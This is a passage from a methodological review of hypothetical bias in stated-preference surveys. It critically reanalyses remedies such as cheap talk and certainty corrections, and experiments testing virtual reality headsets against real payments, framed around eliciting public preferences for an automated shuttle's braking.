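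This is good evidence that a cheap online survey can sometimes match real purchases, but the experiment was an easy test because participants couldn't decline to buy, so it could not detect the most common exaggeration. The laboratory data date from 2012 and the online data from 2016, although prices in Japan barely changed in between. Aoki and Akai conclude that environmental attributes of food are less prone to bias than other goods. That is doubtful, because their own table of earlier studies lists bias for organic tomatoes, almonds and tea.

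### Five proposed causes

Researchers don't agree on why the bias occurs. Five explanations recur, and a more realistic scene would address some of the proposed causes much more than others.

The simplest explanation for the gap is that a hypothetical answer has no consequences for the person giving it. In the laboratory experiment on waiting, only the consequences changed, and people answered differently. A lifelike picture of a waiting room would not have made anyone wait. A virtual scene can impose a few real consequences, though. If someone who picks the slower shuttle has to stand in the headset for an extra twenty seconds, they lose that time, but they pay no fare and no pedestrian is in danger.

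People also like to look generous, both to the researcher and to themselves. Economists call the satisfaction of doing good a "warm glow", and a hypothetical donation lets people feel it without paying. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter argue that even real payments to a good cause may be too high, because taking part in such an experiment invites people to feel virtuous. Real payments are therefore a weaker benchmark for choices about good causes, which most resemble questions about AI behaviour. Greater realism seems unlikely to reduce the wish to look good and might increase it. Haghani and colleagues, in the second part of their review, suggest that face-to-face interviews could strengthen this wish. Headset sessions could do the same, because they usually need a member of staff in the room.

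Some respondents don't know what they want. In a 1997 study, hypothetical donations greatly exceeded real ones, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only people who were very certain of saying yes. In a survey about flood protection, uncertain respondents chose more randomly. Experience in a headset could help someone who is unsure because they have never ridden an automated shuttle, but it would help less if they already know what both stops feel like and are torn between comfort and courtesy. A vivid scene could also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Haghani and colleagues cite a warning that people's ratings of their own certainty can depend on entirely irrelevant information.

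Realism should help most when people can't picture what they are choosing. Yue and Tong asked visitors to the Minnesota State Fair about organic and local tomatoes, with and without real purchases. In the hypothetical version, showing real tomatoes instead of pictures removed much of the bias. This is the best evidence in the reviews for making hypothetical questions more concrete, although a virtual street is less realistic than a real tomato. However, a study of how people choose evacuation routes suggested that pictures may exaggerate the importance of whatever they show. Similarly, a virtual shuttle that makes the closing gap very striking might exaggerate the importance of the pedestrian's margin.

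The remaining explanation is the hot–cold empathy gap, in which people mispredict how they will feel. It could account for both the unpleasant food and the San Diego drivers. A virtual scene can narrow the gap if it arouses roughly the feelings that the real event would. But some health economists recommend nearly the opposite, giving people time to cool down and think. In a study of vaccine choices in Vietnam, people who had a night to consider their answers offered less money and made fewer inconsistent choices. Later studies found that time to think reduced the amounts offered by up to about 40%. However, lower amounts aren't always more accurate. When researchers tested extra time in an African hygiene programme, the answers of the group with time to think were further from what people actually did.

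### How well the established remedies work

A virtual reality scene acts mainly on imagination and emotion, so it would have to be combined with remedies for the other causes of hypothetical bias. Survey researchers have developed about ten such remedies. Murphy and colleagues examined nine studies that reported results with and without them. The average ratio of hypothetical to real values fell in every study, and the median across the nine dropped from 2.66 to 1.18. These studies began with unusually large gaps, so the remedies may achieve less where people exaggerate only slightly.

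Only about half of the 56 tests of remedies that Haghani and colleagues collected had real choices to compare with. In the rest, researchers counted a fall in willingness to pay as a success because they assumed that people overstate it. In transport, people often understate it, so a remedy could pass by making answers less accurate. The shuttle question has the same problem because nobody knows the direction of its bias.

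Binding choices have the real consequences that hypothetical choices lack, and they can also improve forecasts. In a study of a new music streaming service, binding choices were better than hypothetical ones at predicting what the same people did five months after the launch. But researchers must be able to deliver at least one of the options, which they can't do when the outcome is a near miss.

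The most common alternative is "cheap talk", a script that economists read to respondents before the questions start. They tell respondents that people tend to answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, give some reasons, and ask them to choose as if the situation were real. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20% on average. According to Crane, the earlier meta-analysis estimated that it closes 41% of the gap. The two figures are compatible. If people say $20 when they would pay $10, a 20% cut lowers the answer to $16, which removes 40% of the excess.

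A cheap talk script can lower the total without making people choose as they would with real money. Bosworth and Taylor (2012) separated the decision whether to buy from the choice of product. The script affected both decisions, but in distinctly different ways than actual payment did. In other studies, the script worked only for people who found the task easy, or it made respondents' preferences less consistent. A script also usually warns people about a particular mistake, and the shuttle's developer doesn't know whether to warn against too much braking or too little.

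Some researchers ask respondents to swear to answer honestly. In one survey that asked people to name a sum, average hypothetical and actual payments became indistinguishable when respondents took an oath. In a hypothetical auction, people who had taken an oath bid more sincerely. Oaths have worked less well in choice experiments. Haghani and colleagues found four studies, and in three the oath left willingness to pay unchanged. None of those three compared hypothetical choices with real ones, so there may have been no bias to remove. An oath also can't correct an honest mistake about how a jolt would feel.

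Consequentiality scripts tell respondents that their answers will influence a real decision. According to Crane, Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis found that this approach removes 95% of the gap between hypothetical and real choices. Results from individual choice experiments are weaker. The scripts persuade people that their answers matter, but the effect on the answers varies. In a survey about renewable energy, people who believed their answers would affect policy were willing to pay more, while those who believed they might actually have to pay were willing to pay less.

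This remedy still suits AI, because a developer who will use the answers to tune the shuttle can truthfully say so, which is not possible in many academic surveys. The renewable energy result suggests asking regular passengers, who would have to live with the braking they chose. People who expect to influence the shuttle but never ride in it would not experience that braking, so the script might make them more willing to favour pedestrians over passengers.

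In a certainty correction, the researcher asks respondents how sure they are after they choose, then discounts the unsure answers, often by counting an uncertain "yes" as a "no". According to Crane, this removed 99% of the gap. The figure is less remarkable than it looks because the researcher sets the cutoff for certainty, and a stricter cutoff turns more answers into "no". Cheap talk offers no such flexibility, as *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* points out. Without real payments to guide the choice of cutoff, researchers can easily correct too much or too little. In the flood survey, allowing for uncertainty raised willingness to pay. For the shuttle, it is unclear how to recode an uncertain answer, since both options are ways of stopping and neither is a natural "no".

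A less familiar method starts from a choice the respondent has actually made. Researchers ask about a recent trip, then ask whether the person would switch if the chosen option were a little worse or a rejected one a little better. In a study of commuters, ordinary hypothetical questions gave too low a value for time, while questions of this kind gave values statistically indistinguishable from those based on real trips. A shuttle operator could cheaply ask passengers, as they get off, whether they would have accepted a harder stop to leave more room. The answers would still be hypothetical, but nobody would have to imagine the ride. Pedestrians who had just crossed in front of the shuttle could answer a similar question.

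### Cheap talk about lives and money

Among these studies, a survey on organ transplants comes closest to a question about values. In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) asked 651 people to choose between policies that differed in cost, lives saved and improvement in patients' quality of life. One group received no script, another received a cheap talk script, and a third received the script and a follow-up question.

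Many people consider it wrong to trade lives for money. An ordinary choice model can't represent this because it treats a saved life as one more attribute with a weight. Smeele and colleagues therefore added a penalty that applies when an option is cheaper than an alternative but worse on something people regard as sacred. They expressed the penalty as the amount of money people would pay to avoid such a trade. This let them separate the value people placed on saving lives from their reluctance to trade lives for money.

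They expected the script to lower what people would pay to save lives, to improve patients' quality of life, and to avoid the forbidden trade. The amount for saving lives fell, but the other two did not change. The script must therefore have changed the relative weights people gave to different goods, and not only the scale in the logit model.

Without the script, religious respondents would pay more than others to avoid trading lives for money. With it, that difference disappeared. Smeele and colleagues conclude that the script made people reflect on the cost without changing their convictions. That is plausible, but the experiment had no real payments for comparison, so it can't establish that the new answers were closer to what people would actually do. Respondents who have just heard that hypothetical answers are unreliable may also lower theirs to please the researcher. The script improved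 the data if the religious respondents reconsidered, but if they only gave the answer they thought the researcher wanted, it erased a genuine moral disagreement that would then be missing from any reward model trained on the results.

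## Experiments that check virtual reality against real payments

Unlike the transplant survey, two experiments with headsets collected real money. Fang and colleagues sold yogurt, and Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, collected donations for the Amazon rainforest. In both experiments, other participants answered the same questions hypothetically, some in a headset and some in a cheaper format. Neither experiment provides convincing evidence that a headset reduces hypothetical bias, but both were so small that they could have missed a useful reduction.

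### Yogurt in a virtual grocery store

Fang and colleagues recruited 256 students outside a campus cafeteria. They advertised a yogurt study and didn't mention virtual reality, to avoid attracting people who like gadgets. Every student had bought strawberry yogurt in the previous six months and received $10 for taking part. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of about fifty. Two groups made binding choices, one from text and one in a headset. The other three made hypothetical choices, one from text, one from pictures and one in a headset.

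The headset groups made a fairly complete shopping trip. They entered from a virtual parking lot with a cart, followed a lit path past the cereal and canned food to the refrigerators, and turned each four-pack around to read its nutrition label. Other shoppers moved around the store, and a clerk greeted the students as they left through the checkout.

Fang and colleagues used the binding text choices as their benchmark. Students who made those choices would pay $2.59 for the original yogurt and $3.01 for the light one. The table shows how much more the hypothetical groups would pay, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error indicates how much an estimate would typically vary if the experiment were repeated with new students. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

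| Hypothetical group | Overstatement, original yogurt | Overstatement, light yogurt |
|---|---|---|
| Headset | $0.76 (0.27) | $0.76 (0.27) |
| Text | $1.02 (0.31) | $0.81 (0.26) |
| Pictures | $0.82 (0.21) | $1.38 (0.26) |
| Headset, without 30 students who reported more discomfort | $0.63 (0.37) | $0.84 (0.37) |

When all participants are included, all six overstatements are significant, so the headset did not eliminate the bias. The headset values were 1.29 and 1.25 times the real ones, slightly below the medians in the meta-analyses.

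The headset has the smallest overstatement for both yogurts, but only by a few cents in two of the four comparisons. For light yogurt, the overstatement is 5 cents smaller with the headset than with text and 63 cents smaller than with pictures. For original yogurt, it is 26 cents smaller than with text and 6 cents smaller than with pictures. Text is therefore the worst format for original yogurt and pictures the worst for light, which is hard to explain unless chance produced much of the pattern.

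If we treat the estimates as independent, the 26-cent lead has a standard error of about 41 cents, so the data are compatible with a headset that removes all of the overstatement seen with text or one that adds 50 cents to it. The 63-cent lead has a standard error of about 38 cents. These standard errors are probably a little too large, because every estimate uses the same binding group as its baseline, and a correction might bring the 63-cent lead to the edge of significance. But that lead is also the largest difference in four comparisons, and the largest of several differences is often sizeable by chance alone.

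According to the paper's abstract, the bias in the headset was not significantly different from the bias with text or pictures. But a later table reports tests in which the headset values are lower than both the text values and the picture values. The test statistics are between 8 and 12, and about 2 is normally enough for statistical significance.

The conflict arises because the later tests use values that the model filled in. Four choices are too few to show much about what any one student would pay, so the model relies heavily on the average for that student's group. Fang and colleagues then compared the filled-in values as if they had measured each one separately. If the model puts the headset group's average 30 cents too low, it will put nearly everyone in that group about 30 cents too low, and the tests don't account for this shared error. In a second version, the researchers simulated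 values from the model's estimates. That doesn't help, because they could simulate any number of values, and more values make any difference look more significant.

The results for light yogurt are inconsistent. In the main estimates, the headset and text groups differ by five cents, and the headset and binding text groups by 76 cents. Yet the later tests give a larger statistic for the five-cent gap (12.5) than for the 76-cent gap (9.5).

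Discomfort is one possible explanation. Fang and colleagues' formula for a student's willingness to pay multiplies the average value by that student's scale parameter, which would cancel out in an ordinary logit model. Students who felt worse after the experiment had an estimated scale less than half that of otherwise similar students, and they were three times as common in the hypothetical headset group as in the hypothetical text group. If the tests used this formula, discomfort could have lowered the headset group's modelled values without its members wanting yogurt any less than everyone else. The abstract's cautious statement is therefore safer to rely on.

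Fang and colleagues could test the reduction in bias directly, although they say they can't because no student took part in more than one group. The reduction is the text group's overstatement minus the headset group's. Both are measured against the same binding group, so that benchmark cancels, leaving a comparison of two randomly assigned hypothetical groups. A decisive test would need many more people per group than the experiment had.

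Fang and colleagues' main analysis also leaves out the 51 students who made binding choices in the headset. It covers 820 choices, four from each of the other 205 students. They had found no significant difference between the two binding groups, so they used only the text group as the benchmark. The headset figures in the table therefore compare hypothetical choices in the headset with binding choices in text, which differ in both stakes and format. When they compared the two binding groups, they tested only whether values were higher in the headset. For original yogurt, the modelled values were lower there. If that difference is real, the gap between hypothetical and binding choices inside the headset is wider than 76 cents.

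### Simulator sickness

Headsets make some people queasy, probably because they see movement that their bodies don't feel. Fang and colleagues asked all students about 16 symptoms, from eyestrain to vertigo, before and after the experiment. Weighted symptom scores rose for 59% of the hypothetical headset group, 39% of the binding headset group and 17–18% of the groups that used text or pictures. Text and pictures don't cause vertigo, so some of these increases must be ordinary fluctuation. Most symptoms among headset users were mild. In the hypothetical headset group, average dizziness rose from 0.04 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 means slight and 3 means severe.

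Fang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 30 affected students in the hypothetical headset group, which left 21. The overstatement for original yogurt was no longer significant. They conclude in the abstract that virtual reality can significantly reduce hypothetical bias among people who don't experience much discomfort.

The estimates in the last row of the table don't support this. The overstatement for original yogurt fell only from 76 to 63 cents, while its standard error rose from 27 to 37 cents. With the old standard error, 63 cents would still have been significant. A simpler model fitted to all the students had given a clearly significant overstatement of 63.5 cents. For light yogurt, the overstatement rose from 76 to 84 cents. The average across the two yogurts went from 76 to 74 cents, so dropping 30 students mainly made the bias harder to measure.

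The estimates also depend on details of the model. In the same reanalysis, the hypothetical text group's overstatement for light yogurt rose from 81 cents to $1.01, even though the group lost no participants. That increase is larger than either change in the headset group.

In another check, Fang and colleagues kept all the students in the sample and let the overstatement vary with the severity of discomfort. They found no significant relationship and describe the results as consistent with their others. But for students with a discomfort score of zero, the headset no longer produced the smallest overstatement for either yogurt. For original yogurt, the overstatement was 64 cents with pictures and 66 cents with the headset. For light yogurt, it was 66 cents with text and 78 cents with the headset.

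Dropping people after the experiment also undermines the random assignment. The students who remained in the headset group were those who tolerated headsets well, while the text group still included people who would have felt ill in one. Any difference between the groups could be due to who was left. The same problem would affect a comparison of hypothetical and binding choices in the headset, because discomfort was more common in the hypothetical group. Asking about motion sickness beforehand and excluding susceptible people from every group would be safer. The alternative is to keep everyone and accept that some answers come from people who feel unwell.

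Either keeping or discarding answers from people who get queasy in the headset would bias what a shuttle developer learns. These people are probably more likely than others to get queasy on a bus, so hard braking may bother them the most. A developer who discards their answers will learn mainly what passengers who don't easily get queasy think. But someone who already feels sick from the headset might object to any braking, even braking they would accept on a real shuttle.

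A four-pack of yogurt is also easy for most people to picture without a headset, so virtual reality might still improve answers about the shuttle even if it doesn't improve answers about yogurt.

### Donations for the Amazon

Few respondents will ever visit a rainforest, which makes it harder to picture. Chung gave people at the London School of Economics (LSE) a nine-minute virtual tour of the Amazon that showed a sloth, a river journey, an indigenous community and logging. It ended with satellite views of two conservation programmes, one protecting 20% of the forest and the other 50%. About half the participants took the tour in a headset, in a room at 32°C and 70% humidity that smelled of rain on soil. The others watched a recording on a tablet, without the heat or the smell. Everyone had first spent two minutes in a headset looking at the Alhambra in Spain, so that the technology would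 feel less novel.

Participants then said how much they would give to each programme. Half of them knew that one of their two answers would be drawn at random and that they would have to pay that amount out of their own pockets. The other half answered hypothetically. Chung read everyone a cheap talk script and reminded them of their budgets. The final sample was 246 people, mostly students. The table shows average donations, with standard errors in brackets.

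| Area protected | Format | Hypothetical | Real | Hypothetical divided by real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Headset | £12.00 (1.41) | £2.33 (0.44) | 5.2 |
| 20% | Video | £10.34 (1.47) | £2.27 (0.37) | 4.6 |
| 50% | Headset | £21.35 (2.56) | £4.03 (0.73) | 5.3 |
| 50% | Video | £17.53 (2.37) | £3.56 (0.66) | 4.9 |

People pledged about five times what others actually gave, despite the cheap talk script. The bias was far larger than for yogurt, perhaps because people look generous when they overstate what they would donate, but not when they overstate what they would pay for yogurt. Real stakes also made people 30 percentage points less likely to give anything.

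The ratios are slightly higher in the headset, and Chung suggests that immersive technology might make hypothetical bias worse. The standard errors give little reason to think so. For the 20% programme, the gap between hypothetical and real donations was £9.67 in the headset and £8.07 with video, a difference of £1.60. Each of the four averages comes from different people, so we can treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference is then the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

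**√(1.41² + 0.44² + 1.47² + 0.37²) ≈ £2.12**

The difference is less than one standard error from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −£2.55 to £5.75, so the headset could have reduced the gap somewhat or increased it a lot. For the 50% programme, the difference is £3.35, with a standard error of £3.62, but the same people valued both programmes, so this is not independent confirmation. Comparing the ratios is also inconclusive, because for the 20% programme the headset's ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% below the video's ratio to about twice as high.

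Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to the headset, because its users also experienced the heat, humidity and smell. They could also look wherever they liked, while the video followed a fixed path.

Chung's exclusions could have made the overall bias look smaller than it was. Chung removed 26 people who refused to give and said they distrusted the organisation running the programme, and three whose answers exceeded £100. Distrust is a convenient reason for not giving when the money is real. If such refusals were more common in the real groups, removing them would raise the average real donation. Answers above £100 seem more likely in the hypothetical groups, so removing them would lower the average hypothetical donation.

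Chung has postponed a fuller analysis of hypothetical bias to a companion study, expected in 2026, and plans to release the data once that study is complete. In June 2026, Chung's LSE profile page listed only the 2025 paper, and the companion study doesn't appear to have come out since. Data on individuals would allow a sharper test than the averages do, and could show whether people who felt most present in the virtual rainforest overstated their donations least, which the 2025 paper doesn't report.

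### Does a headset help people notice scale?

Chung mainly tested whether virtual reality makes people more sensitive to scope, so that they offer more for a larger programme. Chung measured this with scope elasticity, the percentage by which an offer rises when the protected area grows by 1%. An elasticity of zero means that people ignore the size of the programme, and 1 means that their offers rise in proportion to it. The elasticity was 0.588 with the headset and 0.576 with video, both within the range of 0.15 to 0.88 from earlier environmental studies.

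On this evidence, Chung calls the formats equivalent and recommends video for most surveys because it is cheaper and easier to use. The recommendation is sensible because no benefit from headsets has been shown, but the data don't establish that the formats are equivalent. With video, people offered £4.15 more for the larger programme. The headset added an estimated £0.87 to that difference, with a 95% confidence interval from −£1.65 to £3.38. At the upper end, the headset would increase people's response to scope by about 80%.

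Chung also concludes that visual presentations can overcome insensitivity to scope. But the experiment had no text group, so people might have responded to scope just as strongly after reading a paragraph. The test was also fairly easy, because each participant valued both programmes, and few people who have just offered £5 to protect a fifth of the forest will offer the same or less for half of it. A harder test would show each person only one programme and compare the averages.

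The scope results are more informative about hypothetical stakes. In the headset, people offered £8.90 more for the larger programme when the question was hypothetical, but only £1.52 more when they had to pay. With video, the figures were £7.70 and £1.36. Anyone relying on the hypothetical answers would overestimate the value of the extra protection almost sixfold. This illustrates Fitzgerald's concern that hypothetical stakes can distort the effect of a change as well as the average answer.

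However, the distortion almost disappears in proportional terms. Headset users offered 78% more for the larger programme when the question was hypothetical and 73% more when it was real. With video, the figures were 70% and 57%. People exaggerated how much they would give to the forest by a similar factor for both programmes.

If the same holds for the shuttle, hypothetical answers could show how much better people think two metres of margin is than one. They would be less reliable on how much hard braking people would accept for an extra metre, which is what the developer most needs to know. To answer that, people must weigh a benefit to someone else against a loss to themselves, as they do when deciding on a donation, and there they overstated fivefold what they would give.

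Chung examined why some headset users responded more to scope than others. Those who felt fully present in the rainforest offered £7.14 more for the larger programme, while those who felt no presence offered no more for it. Users who rated the experience as highly realistic also responded more strongly to scope. Users with the most discomfort offered £1.73 more for the larger programme, compared with £6.76 among those with none. This is another reason to think that removing queasy participants could skew the results, since they may value things differently from those who remain.

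It doesn't follow that a better headset, which makes people feel more present and less ill, would produce better answers, because participants were not assigned different levels of presence. Someone who already cares about the rainforest may become more absorbed in the tour and also want to protect more of the forest. Presence and realism also tended to occur together, and neither had a significant separate effect when Chung analysed both alongside emotion.

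The random assignment to headset or video is better evidence. The headset raised average presence from 3.8 to 5.3 on Chung's scale but did not detectably increase sensitivity to scope. If the pattern among headset users were causal, that rise in presence should have added about £1.50 to the difference between the two programmes. The observed increase of £0.87 is compatible with both that prediction and no effect.

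### Real purchases inside a headset

Using a headset might also change what people choose when they really have to pay. If so, binding choices made in virtual reality would be a poor benchmark for behaviour outside it.

In *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world for eliciting consumer willingness*, Nakajima and Mukai (2026) asked 227 students at a Japanese university to choose nine times among three kinds of granola, at prices from 550 to 750 yen, or to buy nothing. About half the students chose from real shelves in a laboratory. The others sat at a desk and chose from a shelf in a virtual supermarket. Everyone received 1,100 yen, minus the price of any granola they had chosen in one randomly selected round, and took that granola home.

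Students at the real shelves were willing to pay an estimated average of about 631, 741 and 717 yen for the three products. The headset estimates were 5, 7 and 12 yen lower, or less than 2%. None of the differences was significant, even after adjusting for students' incomes, tastes and other characteristics.

The experiment can't show whether a headset reduces hypothetical bias, because every student made binding choices and none answered hypothetical questions. Suppose students would say in a written survey that they'd pay 900 yen for cereal that is worth 740 yen to them. A headset might lower that hypothetical answer to 740 or leave it at 900, and Nakajima and Mukai could have obtained the same results in either case. They acknowledge that immersion and realism alone may not be enough to reduce the bias, and recommend comparing hypothetical and real choices inside a headset.

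The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the headset and the shelf are equivalent. An experiment with ten students would probably find no significant difference even if the true one were large. To show equivalence, researchers decide in advance the largest difference they will accept, perhaps 5% of the product's value, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Nakajima and Mukai report no such test, and their main table omits the standard errors, so readers can't calculate the intervals. Still, the estimated differences are so small that the headset quite plausibly made little difference for these cereals.

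Another weakness is that students' choice of time slot determined their group. They booked whichever time suited them, without knowing that the first two days used real shelves and the last two used headsets. The groups were similar in age, income, tastes and other measured characteristics, but students who came later in the week may have differed in some unmeasured way or heard about the headsets from friends. Randomly assigning individuals, as in the yogurt experiment, would have avoided this.

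None of the headset users reported feeling unwell, unlike in the yogurt experiment. Nakajima and Mukai's students sat in front of a single shelf, while Fang and colleagues' students moved through an entire store. Fang and colleagues also asked about 16 symptoms and counted any increase in the total score, so they would have detected much milder discomfort. Even so, the contrast suggests that researchers can avoid much of the sickness by keeping the virtual viewpoint still. That is easy when simulating a shelf of cereal or what a pedestrian sees while standing by the road, but not when simulating what a passenger sees in a braking shuttle.

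### When the headset changes the real choice

An earlier experiment found that a headset can affect choices with real consequences. Meißner, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How virtual reality affects consumer choice*, compared binding choices made in a headset with binding choices made on a desktop screen that showed products as rotatable 3D models. Headset users chose a wider variety of products and were less sensitive to price, but they were no more satisfied with their choices. Nakajima and Mukai, who review the experiment, report that the product was muesli and that headset users bought at higher prices.

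Lower price sensitivity might mean that people valued the muesli more in the headset, or that they chose less consistently, since noise shrinks the price coefficient along with the others. The wider variety fits either explanation, since people could have been trying new things out of curiosity or picking at random. Willingness to pay, which this shrinkage doesn't affect, would help to separate the two explanations, but Nakajima and Mukai note that Meißner and colleagues didn't estimate it.

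The headsets of the time may also have affected the results. *Next Generation Shopping* (Peukert, 2020) describes a related experiment that showed the same supermarket shelf in a headset and on a desktop screen. Participants found the small print on the packages hard to read in the headset, and Peukert, who also worked on the muesli experiment, found that this made the virtual shop seem less useful. If the muesli shoppers had the same difficulty, they may have relied more on the look of the package and less on the details. Newer headsets have sharper displays, so the effect may now be smaller.

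The muesli and granola results don't necessarily conflict. One experiment compared a headset with a screen, and the other compared a headset with real shelves. Both the headset and the shelves let shoppers reach for a life-sized package, so the screen may have been what distorted people's choices. Testing this would require an experiment that included all three.

If a headset does make people spend more, it could appear to reduce hypothetical bias without making hypothetical answers more accurate. Suppose people would pay $3.00 for a four-pack of yogurt in a real shop, but say they would pay $4.00 both in a text survey and in a headset. If they would actually pay $3.60 in the headset, the gap between hypothetical and real payments there is 40 cents, compared with $1.00 for text. The headset seems to have removed 60% of the bias, but the hypothetical answer is still $1.00 above what people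 pay in the shop.

Researchers therefore need a real benchmark outside the headset, even if they also collect binding choices inside it. For yogurt, they can use purchases in a shop. For the shuttle, they could let passengers try both kinds of stop on a closed track and choose the braking for their next ten rides. These choices would show how much passengers mind the jolts, but not how much they value a pedestrian's safety margin, because no pedestrian would be in front of the vehicle.

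## Experiments that compare virtual reality with text, pictures and video only

Most experiments on visual formats collect no real payments, because goods such as nature reserves and street trees can't be sold to individual respondents. Researchers ask the same hypothetical questions in different formats and compare the answers. People often answer more consistently when they can see the options, and their preferences sometimes change. Without real choices for comparison, though, researchers can't easily tell whether the answers are closer to what people would actually do.

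### Consistency and certainty

Bateman and colleagues asked 288 students at the University of East Anglia about land at Holme, on the Norfolk coast. The site had 93 hectares of freshwater nature reserve and 30 hectares of mudflats, and the rest was farmland. Each student chose 16 times between keeping the coast as it was and changing it, which would add £1 to £30 a year to water bills. One group saw the areas as numbers of hectares, another saw fly-throughs of a virtual coast that ran on ordinary PCs, and a third saw both.

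The answers were noisiest with numbers alone. The published error variances imply that the scale parameter, which is higher when answers are less noisy, was about 15% higher with fly-throughs and 27% higher with both than with numbers alone. The difference between fly-throughs alone and both could be due to chance, but adding the numbers did not make the answers noisier. It would therefore be sensible to display the margin in metres in a virtual shuttle scene as well.

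*Using virtual environments to improve the realism of choice experiments* (Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh, 2016) reports a much larger experiment, which used video online. 1,062 recent visitors to New Zealand's Coromandel peninsula ranked six ways of managing each of three beaches. Each option had a seawall, a restored dune or no protection, had houses on the headland or none, and cost up to $100 a year in tax. Everyone saw text and small images. About half could also play a 30-second computer-generated tour of each option, and the scale in that group was 1.31 times as high as in the group without tours.

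That is a large effect given how little people watched. About a fifth of the video group played no videos, nobody played more than six of the 18, and the average viewing time was 73 seconds. The videos may have helped mainly by keeping people interested. In a pilot, 82% of the video group called the survey interesting, compared with 68% of the others, and in the full sample the video group was slightly more likely to finish it.

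In *Can immersive virtual reality increase respondents’ certainty in discrete choice experiments?*, Mokas, Lizin and colleagues (2021) compared text, video and virtual reality on an Oculus Rift headset. They recruited 180 people in Belgium and randomly assigned 60 to each format. Each person chose 12 times between two new designs for a typical Flemish street and leaving it alone. The designs varied in their trees, planters, whether greenery lined one side or both, and a monthly tax of €5 to €50. The video group watched 18-second clips, while headset users could move around the virtual street.

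With the scale for text set to 1, the scale was 1.01 with video and 1.32 with the headset. Mokas and colleagues mark both figures as highly significant, but the published test statistics only make sense as tests of whether the scale differs from zero. The relevant test is whether it differs from 1, the value for text. The headset figure has an implied standard error of about 0.25, so it is only about 1.3 standard errors above 1.

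People also rated their certainty from 1 to 10 after each choice. Headset users averaged 0.35 points higher than text users, a barely statistically significant difference. The video group didn't differ significantly from either group.

Results from an experiment about automated vehicles suggest the opposite. In *Virtual Immersive Reality for Stated Preference Travel Behaviour Experiments*, Farooq, Cherchi and Sobhani (2018) asked 42 students in Montréal and Toronto to choose between a road junction with traffic lights and human drivers and one without lights, where automated vehicles gave way to pedestrians. The students answered after reading a description, again after watching an animation, and again after walking across both junctions in a virtual reality headset.

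Farooq and colleagues conclude that the headset made preferences more consistent. But when they fitted all the answers together, the scale for text and animation was 1.16 times the scale for the headset, so the headset answers were noisier. Their separate model for the headset did fit better than the other two, but it had an extra variable and was fitted to only 42 answers. Each person also gave only one answer in each format, so the data can't show whether people chose inconsistently or had stable preferences that differed from each other's.

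| Subject | Format | Compared with | Relative scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk coast | Fly-through on a screen | Numbers | 1.15 |
| Norfolk coast | Fly-through and numbers | Numbers | 1.27 |
| Coromandel beaches | Optional online videos | Text and still images | 1.31 |
| Belgian street | Video on a screen | Text | 1.01 |
| Belgian street | Headset | Text | 1.32 |
| Road junction | Headset | Text and animation | 0.86 |

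Moving pictures on a screen therefore have better support than headsets, although even the evidence on pictures is mixed. Mokas and colleagues cite one experiment in which images made people's answers more random than text did.

When two options are closely matched, the information in each choice grows roughly with the square of the scale, which rises as noise falls. 100 people answering at a scale of 1.3 therefore provide about as much information as 170 at a scale of 1. That gain easily justifies the cost of optional videos, but not of a headset session that costs ten times as much as an online answer, unless the headset also makes the answers more valid.

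A higher scale also doesn't necessarily mean that people are surer of their preferences. When respondents read that a pedestrian steps off the kerb, one may picture a child and another a jogger staring at a phone. They may give different answers, and an analyst who doesn't know what they pictured will count the difference as noise. A headset shows everyone the same pedestrian, so the noise could fall even if every respondent was already sure. The developer would then have a more precise answer about that pedestrian, but it might not apply to other pedestrians.

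Greater certainty doesn't necessarily mean less hypothetical bias. Discounting unsure answers can bring stated payments closer to real ones, but only if certainty separates people who would pay from people who wouldn't. If a headset made both groups more certain, the same cutoff would separate them less well. In the Belgian experiment, choices with a certainty rating of 7 or above had a scale 3.4 times that of other choices in the headset group, compared with 1.6 times in the text group. Headset users' certainty was therefore a good guide to how consistently they chose, but the experiment didn't test whether it predicted who would pay, because nobody was asked to pay the tax.

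### When the format changes what people prefer

The Belgian groups also preferred different trees. Text readers would pay €10.69 a month for many low-canopy trees and €3.70 for many high-canopy ones. Headset users would pay more for the high-canopy trees, at €9.90 compared with €5.57 for the low-canopy ones. The video group valued the two almost equally, at about €6.50 each.

Mokas and colleagues suspect that text readers misjudged options they had to imagine. They consider the virtual street more accurate, provided that it represents the policy fairly, which is hard to achieve. They acknowledge that people may simply have responded to how attractive the designers had made the taller trees. People viewing a virtual street also don't experience drawbacks such as leaves on their cars or darker living rooms, which text readers who chose low-canopy trees may have had in mind.

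It is unclear whether the headset changed preferences any more than the video did. Mokas and colleagues report that headset users valued many high-canopy trees significantly more than the video group did. But the difference is €3.35, and if the two estimates are independent, their published precision implies a standard error of about €2.30. A broader test compares one model fitted to both groups with a separate model for each. If the groups had identical preferences, the test statistic would average about 43, the number of extra parameters in the separate models. It is 72 for text against the headset but only 36 for video against the headset, so the test gives no evidence that the video and headset groups differed. Chung also found no detectable advantage of the headset over video. When a study compares a headset only with text, any effect it finds may therefore be one that a cheap video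 would also have produced.

The beach videos may have changed preferences too. The video group would pay nothing on average for a 200-metre seawall, while the other group would pay $47. But Matthews and colleagues tested this difference on simulated values, so, as in the yogurt experiment, its apparent significance depends partly on how many values they simulated. When they let the videos shift preferences within a single model, none of the shifts was significant.

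In *Beyond Surveys*, Koundouri, Daglis and colleagues (2026) asked Athens residents about protecting biodiversity, coping with heatwaves, and reducing noise and pollution from traffic. Residents valued biodiversity most and traffic reduction least, and immersive virtual reality affected their preferences for traffic measures. Koundouri and colleagues see this as a reason to use virtual reality in planning. But a headset can reproduce traffic noise far more easily than heat, so the change could reflect what the equipment reproduces best.

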